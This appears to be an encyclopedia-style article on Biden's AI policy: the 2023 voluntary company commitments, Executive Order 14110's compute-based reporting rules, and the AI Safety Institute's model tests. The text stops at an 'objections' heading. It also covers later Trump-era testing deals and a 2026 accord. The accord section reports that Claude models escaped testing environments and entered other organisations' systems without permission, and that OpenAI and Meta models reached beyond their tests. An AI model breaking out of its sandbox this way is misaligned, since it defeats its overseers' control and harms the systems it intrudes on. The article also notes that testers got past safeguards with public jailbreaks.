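# Joe Biden's AI policy: company commitments, Executive Order 14110 and national security

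## What Biden said about AI risk and what powers he had

Joe Biden was President of the United States from January 2021 to January 2025. Large AI models reached the general public in the middle of his term, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Over the next two years, his administration tried to get safety promises and test access from AI companies, make developers report their largest training runs, keep advanced chips from China, and set rules for AI in the military and the intelligence services. Congress passed no general AI law. Biden therefore worked mostly through measures that a successor could cancel, and Donald Trump cancelled the best known of them on his first day back in office.

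The main dates are these:

- October 2022: The White House publishes its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles. The Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- February 2023: Biden signs an executive order that directs agencies to protect the public from discriminatory algorithms.
- 4 May 2023: The heads of four AI companies meet Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House, and Biden drops in.
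- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- November 2023: The Commerce Department sets up the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body.
- 24 October 2024: Biden signs NSM-25, a national security memorandum on AI.
- November 2024: Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirm that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
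- 20 January 2025: Trump takes office and revokes Executive Order 14110.

### The technical and legal terms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For language models, a common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of weights in the model and then by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can calculate this before training starts, which makes compute a convenient trigger for a rule. However, it is only a rough guide to what the finished model will be able to do.

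Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, including by training away its safeguards, so theft of the weights is a separate security problem. Red-teaming is structured testing in which people look for an AI system's flaws by trying to make it fail or do harm.

A statute is a law that Congress passes. It can put new duties on private companies, set penalties and create agencies, and it normally stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is a written instruction from the President to federal agencies. It binds the agencies, but it applies to private companies only where the President already has legal power over them. Any later President can revoke it. The reporting rule in Executive Order 14110, for example, rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President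 demand information from industry for national defense. A presidential memorandum works in much the same way but is less formal, and one on national security can have classified parts. A voluntary promise has no legal force of its own.

Biden had the last three of these, plus any powers he could find in old statutes. He also asked for new statutes. When he signed the order in October 2023, Congress was still at an early stage of debating AI safeguards, Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Biden signing new AI order*. Nearly fourteen months later, Shivaram (2024), in *Biden's legacy on AI policy*, described lawmakers of both parties as interested but still slow.

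The legislation Biden asked Congress for in any detail was also narrower than a law on AI models. In speeches in April, June, July and October 2023, he called for much the same privacy legislation, with limits on the collection of personal data and a ban on advertising targeted at children. He also mentioned AI bills and thanked Senator Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, for working on them, but he did not say in any of the four speeches what a law on testing or licensing AI models should contain.

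### Biden's remarks in 2023

On 4 April 2023 Biden met his science advisers, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, to discuss AI. The session was private (Ambrose, 2023, *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*), but he first spoke briefly in front of reporters. When one asked whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be" (Biden, 2023, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*). In his prepared remarks, he said more firmly that technology companies had a responsibility to make their products safe before releasing them. He named bias, disinformation and threats to privacy among the risks, and disease and climate change among the problems AI might help with. He also compared AI to social media, as he would again in June and July, saying that social media had already shown the harm a powerful technology could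 do without safeguards, especially to young people.

A month later Harris and senior officials met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Biden joined briefly and told the executives, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger." He said he hoped they could "educate us," the Associated Press reported. The White House summary (2023) gives a much longer list of risks, covering security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. It attributes the list to the President and Vice President together, so it is weaker evidence of what Biden himself said.

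In June 2023, Biden told researchers and advocates at a San Francisco hotel, "I have a lot to learn" (*Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has 'enormous promise'* (2023) listed job losses among the dangers he raised there. According to the transcript of his public remarks, he mentioned bias, disinformation and privacy, and referred generally to the economy, but said nothing specific about jobs.

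On 21 July 2023, Biden stood with the leaders of seven companies to announce their voluntary commitments. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said Americans could see that advanced AI had "the power to disrupt jobs and industries." He also spoke of possible threats to democracy and called the expected pace of technological change "an astounding revelation to me, quite frankly." He described benefits in areas "from cancer to climate change." He called the companies' commitments real and concrete but only a step, because managing the risk would take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight."

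In his *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2023), delivered on 19 September, Biden slightly changed his May wording about AI to "enormous potential and enormous peril." He said AI should be a tool of opportunity, not a weapon of oppression, and that people had to govern the technology instead of "having it govern us." He offered to work on this with competitors as well as allies.

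Biden's fullest statement on AI risk was his speech of 30 October 2023, just before he signed Executive Order 14110. He had hedged in April, but now he said of AI, "It must be governed." The best-remembered passage is about deepfakes, which are fake but convincing audio or video of real people. He said fraudsters could use a three-second recording of someone's voice to imitate it well enough to fool the person's family. He recalled watching a deepfake of himself and thinking, "When the hell did I say that?" He wanted clear labels on AI-generated content, so that people who heard a relative's voice on the phone asking for money would know whether it was real.

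Biden's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023) also raised dangers he had barely mentioned before, including chemical, biological and nuclear risks and hackers using AI to attack the software that society runs on. He gave a concrete example of discrimination, biased tools that help decide who gets housing, benefits or a job, and announced a study of AI's effect on the labor market. He gave nearly as much attention to AI's benefits, citing weather forecasts, the Webb space telescope, quicker routes for commuters, and better and cheaper cancer drugs.

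Executive Order 14110 did not create a licensing system, though Biden described one in the speech when he said the order would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them. He was closer to the truth in his next sentence, when he said that companies must tell the government about their large systems and share test results.

### From deepfakes to bioweapons and concentrated power

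Biden was the first president to mention AI in a State of the Union address, according to Shivaram. In 2024 he spoke about it at greatest length in his last UN speech, on 24 September (*Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*, 2024). He said AI would change "our ways of life, our ways of work, and our ways of war" and could bring scientific progress at a pace never seen before. He described risks "from deepfakes to disinformation to novel pathogens to bioweapons" and warned against giving dictators "more powerful shackles" on the human spirit. He also admitted how little anyone knew about AI and called the agreements reached so far "just the tip of the iceberg."

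Biden spoke about AI repeatedly in his last days in office. In a foreign policy speech at the State Department on 13 January 2025, he asked his successor to continue his work on AI and climate, a choice that NHPR's *Biden puts AI and climate at the top of the list* (2025) described as somewhat surprising. In his farewell address two days later, he called AI "the most consequential technology of our time, perhaps of all time." He said it might help end cancer, but without safeguards it could threaten rights, privacy, work and national defense. He added that America, not China, must lead in developing it.

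In the same address, *'I Want to Warn the Country'* (2025), Biden warned of a "tech-industrial complex," modelling the warning on President Eisenhower's 1961 one about the military-industrial complex. The phrase refers to the wealth and influence of technology companies, though people sometimes take it as a comment on AI. Biden went on to discuss social media and the collapse of the free press before he got to AI. He linked the two subjects in one line, "the people must govern," which he tied to the age of AI.

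Biden's emphasis changed across these speeches. He raised bias, privacy and disinformation from the start, then added jobs in July 2023 and weapons in October. By the speeches of September 2024 and January 2025, he no longer mentioned biased algorithms by name and gave some of the space to war and rivalry with China. The audience explains only part of this change. A speech to the General Assembly was unlikely to dwell on domestic concerns such as housing, but Biden had already mentioned weapons to a domestic audience in October 2023.

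Biden hardly mentioned loss of human control, meaning an AI system that pursues its own ends and that people cannot stop. His 2023 UN line about technology governing "us" comes closest, but it could equally mean dependence on machines or on the companies that own them. When he described an AI harm in any detail, it usually came from people or organizations, such as scammers, hackers, dictators or companies seeking teenagers' attention.

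### Harris, the aides and other influences

Introducing Biden at the signing, Vice President Harris spoke of a "moral, ethical, and societal duty" to protect the public and share the benefits of AI. In London two days later, she again listed deepfakes, privacy violations and algorithmic discrimination as the predictable threats that the administration had taken up before generative AI became famous (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). When the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024, national security adviser Jake Sullivan stressed human rights and the priorities of developing countries (Sullivan, 2024, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Biden later presented the resolution as a start on global rules.

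Bruce Reed, deputy chief of staff for policy, led the government-wide work on AI and was the aide closest to the subject. He had been Biden's chief of staff during the vice presidency and had then advised Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. Politico's *Bruce Reed, summoner of the techlash* (2021) described a contentious meeting in March 2018 at which Reed pressed Facebook executives on privacy and the protection of children. Biden's comparison of AI with social media has the same themes. Reed plausibly influenced it, though Biden may well have reached the same view on his own. After leaving the White House, Reed returned to the cause of children and technology, as Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* announced.

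Most of what the public knows about how Biden formed his views comes from interviews his aides gave around the signing, when they had good reason to portray him as engaged. Reed told Boak and O'Brien that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone." Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, read bad AI poetry and heard cloned voices. He had also listened to a Nobel Prize-winning physicist on the origins of the universe, and to a scientist who used AI to model extreme floods. At Camp David he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Reed, who watched it with him, said Biden "saw plenty more to worry about" in it. This aide's anecdote is the clearest link on record between Biden and the fear of AI escaping human control.

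According to the same interviews, Biden's science council and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings, and a half-hour session to finish the order ran to 70 minutes. Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, recalled Biden's instruction: "We can't move at a normal government pace." Fortune (2023) reported that by June top officials were meeting on AI two or three times a week while Zients's office prepared a set of federal actions. Barack Obama also helped. The Blaze, summarizing an NBC News report based on aides to both men, wrote that Biden and Obama discussed AI by phone in June 2023 and that Biden then asked Obama to work with his team on the policy.

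Labor and civil rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, also pushed the White House to address harms that AI was already causing, such as mistaken arrests after faulty facial recognition.

Jason Matheny held senior technology posts in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that he used a little-known law to bring in staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Both Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor, which some critics call a conflict of interest. Matheny left months before ChatGPT came out, so the documents are much better evidence of who was drafting policy inside the government than of what persuaded Biden in 2023.

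## Getting companies to promise safety and let their models be tested

In the summer of 2023, no law let Biden make AI companies test their models before release, so the White House asked them for promises. On 21 July, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) joined on 12 September. Apple signed in July 2024, after launching its own AI product.

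### The eight commitments

In the first of two commitments on safety, the companies promised to have their own staff and independent experts red-team their models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the dangers they were to look for: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hacking ability, control of physical systems, bias, and a model's capacity to copy itself. Self-copying is closer to the fear of losing control of AI than almost anything Biden said in public. Outsiders could see whether a company published red-teaming results but could not easily judge how thorough the work was, because the document set no minimum amount of testing and no standard for passing.

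The second commitment was to "work toward" sharing information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The only concrete step was to set up or join a forum for this. It is hard to check what members of a forum tell each other, even though their membership is easy to confirm.

Under security, the companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models by limiting access to staff who needed it, storing the weights securely and running a program to detect insider threats. Meta publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download, so it had to guard those only until release. Outsiders can hardly check whether a company is protecting its weights, because describing its defenses in full would help thieves. The companies also promised to reward people who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or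 prizes, or by adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty program. This promise is easy to check because companies have to publicize a reward program for it to attract reports.

The remaining four commitments came under the heading of trust. The companies promised to build watermarks or other marks of origin into AI-generated audio and images, along with tools to detect them. This did not cover text or content that people can readily tell from reality. Anyone with access to a product can test whether its output has such a mark. The companies also promised a public report on every significant new model, covering its abilities, limits, safety tests and effects on fairness. The existence of a report is easier to verify than anything else in the document, though companies could leave out dangerous-capability results they thought irresponsible to publish.

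The last two promises were to prioritize research into harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and to develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer. Both are so broad that almost any large technology company would do something that meets them.

The July text was also narrow in scope. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier," which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought this explicit focus on frontier models notable. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that a company could release a new model as capable as GPT-4 without those commitments applying to it.

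For the second group of companies, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed how to determine which models the promises covered, using each company's own most advanced model as the comparison. Otherwise, a company some way behind OpenAI might never have produced a model that the promises covered. The revision also softened the red-teaming promise by adding that companies should consider the listed dangers "where relevant" to a model's abilities and use.

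### Whether the companies kept their promises

The White House set up no system for monitoring compliance. The most thorough check came from four university researchers, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as "external red-teaming" or "report limitations," and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point for an indicator if it had published enough evidence of meeting it by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

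The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every listed danger |
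| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only two shared non-public information with the government |
| Protecting weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 34% | Many companies had no bounty that clearly covered AI |
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Eight companies got full marks without making audio or image models |
| Public reporting | 64% | Every company described what its models could do |
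| Research on harms to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Helping with major problems | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |

The two figures for weight protection differ because the paper scores Palantir inconsistently. Palantir gets zero on this commitment in the summary, which makes the average 17%, and full marks in the detailed results, which makes it 23%. Both averages are very low, and even the best of the main AI developers (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) got only two of the three points.

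Wang and colleagues looked only at what the companies had made public, and public reporting was the only commitment that clearly obliged them to publish anything. A zero therefore means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company was securing its weights, which could reflect either poor security or sensible secrecy. They argue that companies could disclose more without helping attackers, since at least one company had met each of the three indicators.

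The researchers were also generous in giving companies credit for constructive steps even when they did something else that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

It is harder still to tell whether the promises changed anything. The July 2023 signatories scored 69% on average and the September group 45%. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Both groups of 2023 signatories had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. If so, much of the high scores reflects what the leading companies would have done anyway. The researchers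 recommend that future promises come with regular public reports, partly so that people can see what each company changed.

They also cite an earlier check by Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review*, who asked the first seven companies about their progress after one year and heard back from six. Heikkilä found signs of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and letting outsiders report flaws. The two checks used different evidence and largely agree. The leading developers carried out much of what outsiders could verify, while several of the other companies did little.

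Critics had expected this from promises that carried no penalties. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that self-regulation alone was unlikely to produce strong safeguards, and warned that the laws meant to replace the commitments might take a long time to pass. The administration's own July text called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and in September the White House (2023) described them as an "important bridge to government action."

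Fourteen weeks after the first companies signed, Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required some reporting on the largest models. But Congress never passed the law that was supposed to follow, and Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after it was issued. The revocation did not cancel the commitments, which the companies had said would stay in effect until regulations covered substantially the same issues. No such federal regulations existed in December 2026, so the commitments are nominally still in effect. The critics were right about how long the gap before regulation would last. The defenders' strongest point is that the promise of outside testing gave the government something to build on.

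### The AI Safety Institute and its first tests

The administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during Britain's international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Its job was to work out how to test advanced models, write guidance and run tests with companies that agreed to them. NIST is not a regulator, and the institute could not demand a model from a company or stop a release. NSM-25 later gave it further tasks in national security.

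The institute had little money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, while the British government had started its own testing body with £100 million. In February 2024 the institute launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations to help it develop its methods. All 16 signatories of the voluntary commitments joined, so each earned a point for belonging to a forum. But Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used the consortium to give the government non-public information.

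The voluntary agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the institute in August 2024 went further. They gave the institute's staff access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Because of these agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to get the study's point for sharing information with the government.

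The first published results were for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American and British institutes tested together. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards. On a set of 40 public hacking challenges, the model had a success rate of 32.5% in the American tests, slightly below the 35% of the best model used for comparison. In biology it did worse than human experts on most tasks, though it improved when it could use specialist software. The American testers defeated its built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. They noted that other AI systems had the same weakness.

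The two institutes then tested OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on biology, hacking and software development. It solved 45% of the American hacking challenges, ten percentage points more than the best comparison model, and the extra successes were in cryptography. On the other two subjects it performed about as well as existing models. The version the institutes received had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. They adapted their setup to compensate, but warned that a version better at using tools might have scored higher.

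In both cases the institutes called their findings preliminary and said they had limited time and resources. A low score in such a test is weak evidence of safety, because testers with more time might have found abilities that these tests missed. The institutes also published their results after the models were released. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October 2024, and the findings followed on 19 November. o1 came out on 5 December, and the findings followed on 18 December. Even so, government staff had examined two leading models for dangerous abilities before the public could use them, which no American agency could do when Biden met the company heads in May 2023.

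### From AISI to CAISI

The institute survived the change of president, but with a new name and purpose. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI remained the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested. Its new job was to focus on risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, look for security problems in foreign AI systems, and oppose foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome to American companies. Its mission no longer included the wider harms to society in the 2023 commitments, such as bias. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek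 less capable and less secure than American ones.

Testing then expanded under the Trump administration, which had come in promising to reduce oversight. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. One reason was Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The company had limited the model's release in April because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which alarmed officials, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

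On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government review their most advanced models before release. Officials spent two months working out the details and presented a framework to the companies at the White House in early August. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the threshold for which models qualify is classified and that companies can submit a model up to 30 days before its public release. As described, the 30 days is a maximum, so a company could give the testers far less time.

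Forlini (2026) reported on the day of the meeting that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Fortune (2026) added two days later that the companies present had agreed to it, while smaller AI developers were unhappy about the secrecy. Some confidentiality makes sense for tests that involve weapons or hacking. But nobody outside the government and the participating companies can turn a secret framework into a scorecard, as Wang and colleagues did with the public wording of Biden's commitments.

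### The accord of September 2026

The next promises followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a testing environment onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

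*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.

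| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) |
| Main content | Eight promises, from red-teaming to watermarks and research on bias | Four layers of internal control and audit |
| Stage | Mostly before and at public release | Training and deployment |
| Outside checks | Independent experts in red-teaming, rewards for reporting flaws, public reports | An external auditor, with reports to a board committee |
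| Deadlines | None, though companies were to start at once | First steps due by 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Penalties | None | None |

Five of the six companies, all but xAI, had also signed in 2023. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the first seven signatories, were not among the six. The accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments because it covers training, when a model can already do damage, as the escapes from testing had just shown. It also has someone outside the company check whether the controls work, which the earlier commitments did not.

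It is also much narrower. The four layers include nothing on watermarks, discrimination or public reports on each new model. Companies hire their own auditors, and the audit reports go to the board. An outside researcher trying to repeat the 2025 study on the accord might have very little material to work with.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding," but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies for deceiving consumers.

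The arguments over the accord were similar to those of 2023. The companies had already adopted or promised some of its measures, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate, including to make models safer. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

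The signatories disagreed on what would come next. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as finished work, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The text acknowledges that it may later make sense to turn the measures into law, but on the day he signed it, Trump promised not to limit AI development.

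The government has followed up on the accord more actively than Biden's White House did on the commitments. In October its AI task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed the first deadlines. By the end of the month each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027.

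The promise on board oversight is looser. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same January date. The auditors must be in place by New Year, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for them to finish their work.

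## Requiring reports on the largest training runs: Executive Order 14110

Under the voluntary commitments of 2023, each company decided what to tell the government. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October that year, required developers of the largest models to report some of that information. The reporting requirement takes up less than one of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register, where it was published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

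The order's eight principles cover safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. To carry them out, Biden gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). Researchers at Stanford University divided the text more finely and counted 150 tasks. Bruce Reed chaired a new White House council that coordinated the work.

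### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed that it intended to. The company had to tell the government about:

- **Training:** its current and planned work on such models, and how it was protecting that work from attack and tampering.
- **Weights:** who owned and held them, and how the company was guarding them.
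- **Red-teaming:** the results of tests that followed guidance from NIST, the government's standards agency, and what the company had done to make the model safer. Until NIST wrote the guidance, companies had to report any tests they had already run on biological weapons, hacking, the use of software tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-copying.

Anyone with a large enough computing cluster, including an individual, also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

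The reporting requirements did not require companies to run tests or meet a safety standard. A company that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon would have had no results to report, though officials would at least have learned that it had not checked.

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) and is useful in a wide range of contexts. Its training generally uses self-supervision, in which the model predicts parts of the data without human labels. It must also perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The definition gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to develop or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful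 automated hacking; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation."

A model with safeguards against these uses still counted, which is sensible given how easily the AI Safety Institute's testers later got around Claude's.

### The thresholds and what they meant in practice

The order set interim thresholds based on computing power, which applied until the Commerce Department chose its own. In September 2024 the department proposed some changes:

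| | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Same |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second | More than 10²⁰, "without sparsity" |
| Connections within the cluster | Over 100 gigabits a second, in a single data center | Over 300 gigabits a second, with no single-site condition |
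| Timing of reports | Ongoing | Quarterly |

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is 38% of the threshold. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to cross it. Researchers cited by Harris and Jaikaran estimated that GPT-4 was just under the threshold and that no model trained by the time of the order exceeded it. Biden's officials had set the threshold to cover the next generation of models.

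The biological threshold was a thousand times lower. A model with 10 billion parameters would reach it after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The lower threshold makes sense if a small, specialized model could help design a pathogen, but such a model would not easily meet a definition that requires tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses.

For the cluster, the natural unit is Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order. At its peak it performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, so a cluster at the threshold would have about 100,000 of them. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40% of the peak is a reasonable figure for a large training run:

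10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

So a cluster just large enough to report could train a model just large enough to report in about a month. A smaller cluster of 25,000 H100s would need just under four months, and the company would have to report the model but not the cluster.

The proposed rule excluded sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero and doubles the H100's advertised speed. If officials had counted it, 50,000 H100s would have reached the threshold.

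### Why Biden used the Defense Production Act

Biden had no AI law to draw on, so he used the Defense Production Act. The Act lets the President demand information from "any person" whenever he judges it necessary for administering the Act, and this expressly includes information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, already used this power to survey defense suppliers.

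In the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), the department argued that American defense companies will need dual-use foundation models to keep up with foreign rivals. Makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI, and these models could make their products much better. The department said the government therefore has to know how many companies are building the models, in case it needs to encourage more. On this reasoning, a company's safety tests and security measures are also information about the defense industry, because the government has to know whether the models are reliable enough for work in which an accident could kill someone, whether an attacker could disable or manipulate them, and what an enemy could do with one.

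### What the agencies delivered

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. By October, companies had reported red-team results, training plans and large clusters, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). The Defense Production Act generally keeps such answers confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how complete they were or whether officials learned anything important from them.

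The proposed rule of September 2024 would have made this survey quarterly. A company would email the bureau about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to supply anything missing from an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify a complete one. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

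The department took comments until 11 October. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November. The department issued no final version before Biden left office, so work on the regular reporting system that the order called for had produced only a survey and a draft rule.

A separate rule on foreign customers of American cloud companies also never took effect. Biden based it on his emergency economic powers, not the Defense Production Act. The department proposed the rule in January 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). It would have required cloud companies to tell the government when a foreign customer used their computers to train a large model that could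 help with hacking. Without the rule, a foreign developer could rent computing power in the United States and avoid the kind of scrutiny American developers faced.

The agencies got further with most of the order's other main tasks:

| Task | What the order called for | Where it stood in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical guidance | NIST guidance on generative AI and red-teaming | NIST had published its Generative AI Profile, but its guidance on misuse of dual-use models was still a draft |
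| DNA synthesis | Screening of orders and customers by companies that make DNA, backed by conditions on federal research money | The White House science office had finished the framework, and the funding conditions were to start in 2025 |
| Content labeling | A report on watermarking and detection, followed by guidance and rules for the government's own content | The Commerce Department had delivered the report, but the rules for government content were not due until June 2025 |
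| Civil rights | Guidance on algorithms in public benefits, hiring and housing | The departments responsible had issued guidance on all three |
| Agencies' own use of AI | A chief AI officer in each major agency, and safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety | The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had issued one binding memo on using AI, M-24-10, and another on buying it, M-24-18 |

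The White House said in October 2024 that agencies had completed every action due in the first year on time. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* compared such claims with public evidence. Of the tasks that the White House said were finished, Stanford HAI could confirm 11 of the 21 due within 90 days and 49 of the 69 due within 180 days. Agencies may have completed the others, since many of the tasks were internal reports, but the public had to rely on the White House's account. Stanford HAI still found that agencies had moved fast and reported more openly than under earlier AI orders.

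Most of the work completed under the order was guidance, reports and plans. By October 2024 the government had also hired over 250 AI specialists and given more than 150 research teams access to computing power and other AI resources.

### The objections

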